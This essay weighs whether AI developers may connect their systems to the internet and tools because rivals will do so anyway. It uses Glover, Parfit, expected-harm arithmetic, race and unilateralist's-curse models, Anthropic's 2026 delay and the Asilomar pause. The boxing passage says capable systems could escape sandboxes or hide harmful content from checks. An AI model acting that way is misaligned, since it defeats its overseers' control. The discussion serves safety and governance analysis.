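Even if a rival is certain to connect an equally dangerous system, it doesn't obviously follow that connecting one's own is blameless. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 essay that later appeared in Polish (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist would prefer that the research not happen but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it otherwise. Few people take this excuse seriously, since a hired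 killer could use it too, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, at least for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

Glover separates the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits still take all the food. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. A developer whose agents add slightly to the fraud on the internet is therefore responsible for that addition, however small.

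The argument that a rival will make the connection anyway is strongest when harm has a sharp threshold, because once the first connection has crossed it, a second adds no damage. Similarly, one more vote for a candidate who has already won an election changes nothing. When harm grows with use, a second developer usually adds damage of its own, unless it only serves people who would otherwise have used the rival's system.

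#### What the excuse leaves out

Glover rejects a common reply to the scientist, "What if everyone did that?" Another philosopher, David Lyons, had argued that a full description of the act must include the fact that someone else would do it anyway, and that the question then has the same answer as "What if one person did that?" If we leave out what others will do, the question can lead us into disasters, such as disarming alone and being destroyed.

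Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful work instead, which the replacement might not have done. Taking the job makes weapons research a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle may make it less so. Refusing also lets the scientist campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, an AI developer that declines to make a dangerous connection can put its engineers on other work and ask for limits without critics pointing to its own product.

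Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family, little money and no other offers might be justified in taking the job. That exception hardly applies to a leading AI company, because other companies watch its decisions closely.

Some people would refuse to make the connection whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks the principle can mean keeping one's hands clean at other people's expense.

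#### Two gunmen and a poisoner

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act is wrong only when it makes a difference, neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

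In another of Parfit's cases, a poisoner has given a man a drink that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately but painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, because the man is doomed anyway and the poisoner is the real murderer.

Developers who use the replaceability argument see themselves as the bystander. That comparison is fair if a reckless rival has already made the harm unavoidable and connecting a second system does some good. But two developers who each connect because they expect the other to are more like the two gunmen.

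Parfit later changed his explanation. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the effects of single acts are enough, as long as people act on what they have reason to believe. If a person loses nothing by holding back, and there is the slightest chance that enough others will hold back too, they should do so, since it can't make the outcome worse and may make it better. If they would lose something, they must weigh the loss against that chance. Parfit also considers two gunmen who agreed beforehand to shoot. Each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire.

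Philosophers still disagree about cases where one person's refusal has no chance of preventing the harm. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever I do, refusing to join in is pointless, and the fault lies with them. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses the wider problem where enough people could prevent a serious harm but no single choice seems to make a difference. According to *What is the point of helping?*, a reply to her earlier work, Nefsky holds that an act can help towards an outcome without making a difference to it. If she is right, a developer could contribute to shared restraint even when its own decision doesn't change the outcome.

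However, developers seldom know for certain what their rivals will do. Shrader-Frechette (1987), replying to Parfit, recommended probabilistic risk assessment for acts with tiny effects on many people. The same kind of calculation shows how sure a developer must be that a rival will make the connection before that excuse works.

### How sure must a developer be?

Let H be the harm if anyone connects, and r the probability that a rival will connect if the developer doesn't. If the developer connects, the harm is H. If it holds back, the expected harm is rH. The harm it adds by connecting is the difference:

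Added expected harm = H − rH = (1 − r)H

Suppose H is 100 and connecting brings a benefit of 5.

| Probability that the rival connects (r) | Added harm | Benefit minus added harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | −45 |
| 0.90 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 3 | +2 |
| 1.00 | 0 | +5 |

Connecting is unjustified if a developer is 90 percent confident that a rival will connect, but it looks justified at 97 percent. Few people can forecast a competitor's one-off decision precisely enough to tell those two figures apart, and a developer that wants to connect has an incentive to choose the higher figure. The required confidence also rises with the stakes. If H were 1,000, r would have to exceed 0.995.

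Treating 97 percent as certainty ignores the remaining 3 percent, and Parfit lists ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral mathematics. He gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail catastrophically. With many reactors, each containing many components and running for many days, a catastrophe would soon happen.

#### A belief that makes itself true

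Now suppose two developers are in the same position, and each is 97 percent sure that the other will connect. Each expects connecting to bring a benefit of 5 and an added harm of 3, so both connect. The world suffers a harm of 100 for a total benefit of 10, although the harms the developers counted add up to only 6. Afterwards each can say that its forecast was right. If each had put the probability at 90 percent, neither would have connected, and both would have overestimated the chance that the other would.

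The developers in this example take harm to everyone into account, but they still cause it because each treats the other's decision as something it can't influence. But a company that publicly calls a capability inevitable gives its rivals a reason to raise their own estimates of how likely it is.

With many developers, the excuse can work even when nobody expects any particular rival to connect. Suppose there are ten, and each thinks every other developer has an independent 30 percent chance of connecting. The chance that at least one of the other nine connects is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96 percent. The added harm is then only 4, so all ten connect.

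#### Timing and influence

The calculation treats connecting today and connecting next year as equivalent. Suppose the rival is certain to connect, but not for another year, and defenders could use that year to reduce the harm from 100 to 80. Connecting now then adds a harm of 20, four times the benefit, even though r is 1. Timing can also favour connecting, since a small early release would be well worth making if it taught defenders enough to cut the harm of the rival's later launch by 20.

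The calculation also assumes that connecting doesn't influence what others do next. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an AI governance research organisation's assessment of Anthropic's revised policy, raises the concern that other companies will use the revision "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". Suppose a developer's connection makes it 5 percentage points more likely that someone will make another, also with a harm of 100. That adds 5 to the expected harm, which turns the net gain of 2 at r = 0.97 into a net loss of 3.

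Glover calls this kind of influence a spiral when it feeds on itself, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. He points out that it is usually hard to tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will go. A developer can't calculate its own influence exactly, but that doesn't justify treating it as zero.

### When the rival seems more dangerous

The strong version of the replaceability argument has a mathematical form in Tan's model of two rivals deciding when to deploy AGI. Tan presents the players as states, with the United States and China in mind. As before, deploying costs I, a safe system wins its owner a prize V, and an unsafe one costs both players D. The chance of safety, π, rises with the time spent on safety research, but each further year adds less. The model asks how big the prize must be before somebody deploys. With the earlier figures (π = 0.8, I =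 8 and D = 100) and a winner who takes everything, the answers are:

| Who decides | Deploys if V is above | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| A player who expects the rival to deploy | I / π | 10 |
| A player who only wants to avoid an expected loss | (I + (1 − π)D) / π | 35 |
| A social planner | (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π | 60 |

The social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best total result for both players, and so counts the loss from a disaster twice, once for each player. A prize of 20 is enough for a player who expects the rival to deploy, but the planner would require 60. Even a player that never accepts an expected loss would deploy too early if the prize were between 35 and 60, because it ignores the other player's loss. The planner's figure is still low for a worldwide disaster, since the model leaves out everyone except the two players.

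Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant that state is to strike. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't give that protection, so D doesn't appear in the first row of the table.

The saviour premium lowers the bar further for a player that believes its own system is the safer one. The smallest prize for which it will go first becomes:

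(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If the player believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and the rival's 75 percent, it needs a prize of only 3.75 to deploy first, down from 10. If it puts the rival's chance at 70 percent, the required prize falls below zero, so it would deploy first even if winning were worth nothing. This happens whenever D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of being safe is greater than the cost of deploying.

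Now drop Tan's assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. If it deploys with probability r, and nobody suffers a disaster when both wait, then between equally safe players going first is better when:

πV − I > (1 − r)(1 − π)D

The earlier calculation applies here, with πV − I as the benefit and (1 − π)D as the harm. With a prize of 20, the benefit is 8 and the harm is 20, so deploying is worthwhile only if a player is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will deploy. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the player would need to be more than 96 percent sure.

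A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's needs less certainty that the rival would deploy before it decides to go first. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and the rival's at 70 percent, it will go first once it is more than 40 percent sure that the rival would deploy. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, that threshold rises to 64 percent, and it never exceeds two-thirds however bad the disaster. But suppose the player has overestimated its own safety, and both systems are really 70 percent likely to be safe. With the original disaster, it should then wait unless it is more than 80 percent sure that the rival would deploy, which is twice the threshold it would actually use.

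## The case for holding back alone

A developer that keeps its system isolated while others connect theirs can still do some good. It adds no harm of its own, and it may delay the first connection. It can also show that a product is useful without a connection. Some people also think it is wrong to do something harmful even if others do it too.

### How much harm one developer can prevent

The benefit of holding back alone is clearest when harm is proportional, meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of systems connected. If ten developers' agents each cause 10 units of fraud a year, the total is 100. If one developer withdraws its agent, the total falls to 90, even though the other nine stay connected.

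Withdrawing an agent prevents less fraud if its users go elsewhere. Suppose a share s of them move to a rival whose agent causes k times as much fraud per user. The withdrawal then prevents 10(1 − sk) units. If half the users move to an equally dangerous agent, it prevents 5. If half move to one that is twice as dangerous, it prevents nothing, and if 80 percent move to that agent, the total rises by 6. So a careful developer surrounded by careless rivals may do little good, or even some harm, by withdrawing its agent.

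Some users can also make the connection themselves. In 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that let its GPT-4 model browse the web and use services such as Expedia and Slack. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* notes that programmers could already link GPT-4 to almost anything through its API. But official plug-ins would bring that access to people who can't program and make it more rewarding to build new tools. OpenAI had also trained the model to use plug-ins, and outsiders could not train the copies other people used. A developer that declines to build a connection can therefore make it much rarer, though not impossible.

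With threshold harm, abstaining helps only by improving the odds that nobody makes the first connection. In the unilateralist's curse model, with V* at −1, cutting the number of actors from twenty to ten lowers the chance of a wrong connection from 97 to 82 percent. If one actor drops out, the chance falls by 0.6 percentage points when there were twenty actors, 7.9 points when there were five, and 13.3 points when there were two.

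The reduction is only 0.6 points partly because the actor that drops out would probably not have connected anyway. If an actor that was about to connect stops instead, the chance of a wrong connection falls further, from 100 to 96.2 percent. If a wrong connection would cause 1,000 units of harm, stopping prevents about 38 units of expected harm.

### Buying time

A connection that someone will make eventually may do less damage if it comes later. Suppose each of N developers has an independent 10 percent chance of connecting in any given year. The chance that nobody connects in a year is 0.9^N. To find the expected wait W for the first connection, note that one year passes in any case, and that with probability 0.9^N the waiting then starts again:

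W = 1 + 0.9^N × W, so W = 1 / (1 − 0.9^N)

| Developers who might connect | Chance that someone does in a year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 years |
| 9 | 61% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 years |

Ruling out the connection adds about eleven months to the wait if five of ten developers do it, and about five weeks if only one does. The formula counts in whole years, so it never gives a total wait shorter than one year, but the added time hardly changes if developers can connect on any day.

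These gains are fragile. When one of ten developers holds back, the delay disappears if each of the other nine's chance of connecting rises from 10 percent a year to a little over 11 percent. That could easily happen if the developer holding back leaves customers for the others to win. A new open-weight model could also end the delay by letting thousands more people make the connection.

Delay also does little good unless somebody uses the time. In a July 2026 letter, reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need to gain time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". The host of the blog that carried Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* suggested using the time to improve security around biological laboratories and do more work on alignment,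 making AI systems behave as people intend.

If the danger comes from a connection, some of the most useful work is securing the websites and accounts that the system would reach. Their owners could repair security flaws, of which there are many, and add checks on what agents may do. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that Amodei said searches with AI were uncovering flaws on a similar scale across the industry.

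Waiting delays benefits even when people use the time well. Fist and Khan, who favour preparing for a slowdown, warn that slowing AI progress could postpone new cures for diseases and cheap robotic labour. If a developer withholds its AI's access to hospital records, patients who would have benefited must wait.

### Showing others that it can be done

When OpenAI launched its plug-ins, it also offered a tool that ran code in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI admitted that this limited the tool but called the restriction "the right initial tradeoff". Its web browser could only request pages, which ruled out many ways of changing something on a site.

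A product like this can show competitors and regulators what customers manage to do without the access, and how many leave to find it elsewhere. But OpenAI's launch was a poor test, because it included a plug-in from Zapier that could reach users' private data and accounts. Customers who wanted more access than the code tool offered could get it from OpenAI the same day. A developer would have to withhold the access from all its products to learn much about demand.

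A company's responsible practice can also spread through hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

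This account comes from a chief executive defending his own strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates cite the practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while it sets its example, and so draws others into the race.

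One practice does seem to have spread. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI later made the same commitment. But thezvi says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If developers hesitate to copy a practice that requires them to give up some secrecy, they will probably be slower to copy one that removes a popular feature.

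Abstaining may still make a later agreement easier to reach. A developer that has built nothing on a connection has no product to withdraw and no customers to disappoint when somebody proposes a limit. The more developers are in that position, the fewer have a reason to lobby against the limit.

### Refusing whatever others do

Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, described his former colleagues' dilemma in a post quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. They feel that if their companies stop, less conscientious ones will take their place, but that if their companies continue, they may help cause enormous harm.

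Consequences alone can't explain why taking part should matter so much, because the victims are no better off if someone else does the harm. But few people judge only by consequences. We usually hold people more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to stop others from doing, so a developer that refuses to connect its system can reasonably say that a rival who connects one is responsible for the resulting harm.

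This view need not be absolute. Suppose a developer counts harm that it causes as w times as bad as equal harm that it fails to prevent. Connecting then counts as wH, and holding back as rH, where H is the harm and r the probability that a rival connects. The moral cost of connecting is the difference:

(w − r)H

If w is 1, this is the earlier formula for added harm, which gives zero when a rival is certain to connect. If w is 1.1 and H is 100, this formula gives 10 even when a rival is certain to connect, so a benefit of 5 no longer justifies connecting.

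The answer can change again if the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's system would cause a harm of 120, a developer with a w of 1.1 should connect to prevent it, assuming that connecting first would keep the rival out. It should refuse only if its w is above 1.25. Anyone who follows the Solzhenitsyn principle would refuse however much more harm the rival's system would cause.

### Did anyone ask developers to isolate their systems?

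A reader commenting on *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* in 2023 thought AI safety researchers had given up on isolation too early. In the reader's account, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone, and optimists answered that people could keep a dangerous AI in a box. Yudkowsky explained why this would fail, and the reader agreed. By the 2020s, the reader wrote, the optimists had decided there was no point in trying, and safety researchers watched in dismay as companies connected their models to the internet.

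The reader wondered what would have happened if the researchers had pushed hard for isolation anyway. OpenAI might have been more reluctant to connect GPT, and ChatGPT's plug-ins and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot might have come a year or two later, or never. Nobody can know, but the reader thought it was strange to complain that something hadn't happened "when no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'"

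That overstates the history a little, given the early proposals for boxes and the advice on Tegmark's list. But writing about a precaution is different from pressing companies to adopt it. The reader's narrower point is sound. A proof that no box can hold a superintelligence would not show whether developers of much weaker systems would have accepted some limits, or what those limits would have achieved. Another commenter argued that even an imperfect precaution could slow things down, reduce the damage and give more warning.

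The reader had also suggested a way to earn money from an isolated system. A developer could train it on data that left out humans and computers, keep it in a sandbox, check the art and games it produced for anything dangerous, and then sell them. Safety researchers could also study it there. The reader recalled being told that this might delay the problem a little but would not work for the most capable systems, which could see through the simulation, break out of the sandbox or hide something harmful in the games.

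Others in the discussion thought developers would have resisted, because they want their systems to be as capable as possible. They had good reason to think so, since customers value connections so much. But OpenAI shipped its code tool without internet access, so developers may accept a limit on one feature even if they would reject full isolation.

The objection about the most capable systems is harder to answer. As an AI becomes more capable, it needs less access to do damage, so its developer has to restrict it more tightly and gives up more of its usefulness. At some point it may be better to connect a weaker system than to isolate a stronger one. Isolation is therefore most useful for systems that could do serious harm if connected but couldn't yet get around the limits if isolated. That period might be short, but safety researchers could use it to study such systems while mistakes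 would still do fairly little harm.

### What holding back costs

The most immediate drawback is lost business. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Companies therefore don't want to go first, even when they all want to slow down.

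OpenAI recently made some of this sacrifice. After finding that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. It later released Astra even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A company can therefore pause and still go ahead without resolving the concern that led to the pause.

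According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

A company that falls behind may lose influence too. Amodei says the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, because it can pull others along with more force, but still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a developer that loses some customers by withholding a connection keeps some of its power to set an example. A small developer has less influence to lose, but its example may also attract less notice.

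### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic gave a recent example of a company acting alone. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

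According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also decided to wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models, and paused the general release of new advanced models. These measures limit how models are trained and used, not what they connect to. Anthropic can give the delayed model as many tools as it likes when it arrives, and the Claude agents already on sale keep the tools they have. But the measures give some idea of how much one company can achieve by slowing down while its rivals continue.

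The training delay probably does little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies the pace of AI development, puts the median effect at only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale work continues and will make up for part of the lost time.

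The formula for waiting suggests why a short pause by one company gains so little. If one of ten developers ruled out a connection for six weeks, it would remove about a tenth of the risk for those 42 days and delay the expected first connection by about four days. This is close to the AI Futures Project's figure only by coincidence, since the two calculations measure different things.

The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He also sees value in practising the technique, because at least one company would already know how to run a longer wait if governments later required one.

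Delay was only part of the purpose. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and Mathur reports that it was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. These changes could make its next model safer even if holding back delays dangerous capabilities by only three days.

Neither Amodei nor Lifland thinks six weeks is enough. Știrile ProTV reports that Amodei said in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He will accept a limited disadvantage from holding back alone, but for anything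 larger he worries about who else would go ahead.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. WSOC-TV reports that its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't show how investors judged the delay.

The same critic argues that outsiders can't check the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides what counts as safety work exempt from the 14-day wait. The critic still believes that Anthropic did delay something, because its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

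A developer that withheld a connection from its products would be easier to check, at least in part. Customers can see whether an agent has a web browser or can send email, but not what the developer's unreleased systems can reach.

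## The case for deciding as a group

A developer that decides alone, whether to connect or to hold back, acts on its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues think that well-meaning actors in a unilateralist situation should rely less on their own judgement. Under their principle of conformity, each actor becomes less ready to act alone, to the point where the unilateralist's curse can be expected to cause no excess action.

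The principle applies to actors who want what is best for everyone, so it gives a developer that cares only about profit no reason to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways for the others to follow it. Developers can share what they know before anyone decides, each can discount its own estimate, or all can accept a group's decision even when they think it is wrong.

### Sharing information first

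Developers disagree partly because they have seen different evidence. Before connecting agents to hospital records, one developer may have tested how often its agent leaks private data, and another may have studied how attackers hijack similar agents. If they share their results, including failed tests and near misses, their estimates of the risk should move closer together.

In the model of the curse, pooling estimates makes a harmful connection much less likely. In the earlier case of five developers and a connection whose true value, V*, is −1, there is a 57.8 percent chance that at least one developer connects on its own estimate. If the developers instead act on the average of their estimates, their errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. The average is then above zero, leading the group to connect, only 1.3 percent of the time.

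Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing information can be slow and costly, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. Sometimes the information is dangerous. A developer that explains exactly how its agent escaped from a sandbox teaches others how to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the unilateralist's curse to leading AI companies, adds that these companies would have to build trust with each other, stay within antitrust law and deal with differing worldviews. Rivals that meet to discuss which features to withhold can look like a cartel. Test results and incident reports should be easier to share, since they needn't reveal how a company built its model.

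### Discounting one's own estimate

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. In the model, its decision matters only if all the others hold back, and in that case they probably value the connection less than it does. So it should judge the connection's value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Careful bidders at auctions do the same when they bid less than they think an object is worth.

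Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible connections also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer that estimates a connection's value at +1 should expect the true value to be only about +0.5, because large estimates tend to contain large errors. If it is the only developer, it should still connect. If three others could also connect and all estimated the value below +1, the expected value falls to about zero.

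The best threshold, T, is the estimate at which a developer has nothing to gain or lose on average by connecting:

Expected V*, given that one's own estimate is T and all others are below T = 0

For one developer T is 0, for two it is 0.54, and for four it is 1. With V* at −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 means that a developer wrongly connects only if its error is above +2, not just above +1. The chances that at least one of four does so are:

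Threshold of 0: 1 − 0.8413⁴ = 49.9%

Threshold of 1: 1 − 0.9772⁴ = 8.8%

The drawback is that the group misses more good connections. If V* were +1, the chance that all four hold back would rise from 0.06 to 6.3 percent. For a smaller benefit of +0.5, it would rise from 0.9 to 22.9 percent.

The method also depends on the other developers following it. If one of the four ignores the threshold and connects on any positive estimate, the chance of a wrong connection goes back up to 21.5 percent. And a developer needs a rough idea of how many others could make the connection, which is hard to get once a comparable open-weight model is available.

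#### What perfect reasoners would do

Fully rational developers would make some such correction without being told to, so the curse would be milder for them. Suppose a connection is equally likely to be good or bad, and fifteen developers each run a test that correctly identifies which it is 75 percent of the time. If the connection is bad and each developer simply acts on its own result, there is a 98.7 percent chance that at least one will make the connection.

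A rational developer whose test came out "good" would notice that its choice matters only if the other fourteen hold back. If they hold back because their tests came out "bad", it should hold back too. But if all fifteen reason like this, they will hold back whatever their tests found, so holding back is no longer evidence of a "bad" result, and each should trust its own test after all. One stable solution is for each developer with a "good" result to connect with a probability of about 15 percent.

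A bad connection then goes ahead 43 percent of the time, and the rate stays close to 42 percent no matter how many developers are added. The group also misses a good connection 18 percent of the time. A simple majority vote would go wrong only 1.7 percent of the time in either direction. So even perfect reasoners would do much better if they talked to one another.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, since we reason imperfectly and can seldom put a single number on a real project's value. A developer can still ask why nobody else has made a connection that looks so attractive. The others may not have thought of it or may lack the software, in which case their inaction is weak evidence about the danger.

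### Accepting a group decision

The third way lets everyone keep their own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought." A developer can keep arguing that a connection is safe but doesn't make it unless the group agrees.

Even an arbitrary rule about who decides would help. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group in which only the tallest member may decide. That member is no wiser than the others, but the group makes mistakes only as often as one person would, however large it grows. At V* = −1, that is 15.9 percent of the time.

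A majority vote does better because one optimist can't carry it. With five developers, a harmful connection goes ahead only if three, four or all five overestimate it enough to vote for it. There are ten ways to choose three developers out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is:

10 × 0.159³ × 0.841² + 5 × 0.159⁴ × 0.841 + 0.159⁵ = 3.1%

The table compares the methods for five developers, for whom the best threshold is about 1.13.

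| How the five decide | Harmful connection made (V* = −1) | Good connection missed (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One developer decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Each connects only above the threshold | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These figures again assume independent errors. If all five developers made the same error, a vote would be no better than one developer's opinion.

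A group doesn't always need to hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs where these already prevent people from acting alone. But if each country makes its own law, any one country can allow the project alone, and the one that thinks best of it is the most likely to do so. An agent that one country permits can reach websites in all the others.

When people can't organise a vote, each of them can imagine how one would go. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can't consult everyone else who has it, but they can consider whether most of those people would approve of a particular connection. This works less well than a real vote because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains those who know they are unusually optimistic.

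#### Who should vote

The simplest choice of voters is everyone who could make the connection. But their vote would lean towards connecting, because it leaves out people who chose not to build powerful AI.

Limiting the decision to the actors who can make a connection leaves out the people who would bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where two of three capable actors favour a project that almost all of the millions affected oppose, and suggest that a wider vote might be morally preferable. For an AI connection to hospital records, the wider group would include patients and the hospitals that control the records. Patients know better than a developer how much a leak would hurt them, even if they may know little about how AI agents fail.

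There is also a case for excluding developers from a vote if they won't accept its result. Suppose four of five developers agree to abide by a vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will connect its system whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let the fifth influence the others' choices while giving up none of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage it to accept the result next time.

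Some companies have begun to ask the public about agents. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States took part in a forum involving Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. According to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, the forum used Deliberative Polling, in which people deliberate rather than only answer a survey. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users saw the most value in them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* says such discussions also cover the limits agents should observe, and argues that AI labs shouldn't settle these matters alone. Such a poll can show companies what people think after discussion, but the companies still make the decision.

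### The pause on recombinant DNA research

In 1974, biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues cite these biologists as an example of a group that created its own way of deciding.

Three years earlier, the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had been planning to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg asked colleagues for their opinions and then postponed that part of the experiment. He had at first seen no real danger in the work (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*), but he let other people's doubts outweigh his own judgment.

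Berg's restraint did not stop the technique from spreading. In 1973 his student John Morrow, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, put frog DNA into *E. coli* without Berg's knowledge. Morrow had chosen frog DNA because it seemed less likely to raise safety concerns, but the experiment suggested that bacteria could copy the genes of almost any animal.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could carry it into other cells. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume with safeguards.

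Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many scientists disliked the pause but everyone observed it. Nobody enforced it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for an institute concerned with AI risk, Grace (2015) attributes this compliance to informal pressure among scientists, with help from journals and the National Academy of Sciences.

Grace also found a good reason for scientists not to judge their own projects. Several of those involved noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. An AI developer judging its own agent may well have the same bias. The model of the curse doesn't account for this.

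The final vote at Asilomar may overstate how much the scientists agreed. Only four or five people raised their hands against the organisers' statement, including James Watson, who had helped call for the pause and now wanted it to end. But Grace reports a claim, based on accounts from Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that some scientists were afraid to vote as they believed. A vote corrects individual errors only if people vote honestly, so developers would do better with a secret ballot.

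The public had little say in the conference. Berg chose the scientists to invite, and Fredrickson notes that the conference never formally discussed an open letter from Science for the People, which wanted public participation before the research resumed. In 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, demanded a part in the decision. Giving them one didn't end the research there. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes how a citizen-led board spent months writing research guidelines, which helped make the city a world centre of biotechnology.

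#### How AI developers differ

The biologists belonged to a small field. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who broke its later guidelines. AI companies get their money from many investors and customers, most of whom want them to move quickly.

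The biologists did compete, but mainly for credit, which they earned by publishing. A scientist who secretly did a forbidden experiment would have gained little. An AI company can profit from a connection without publishing how it works, and its rivals may overtake it if it waits, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

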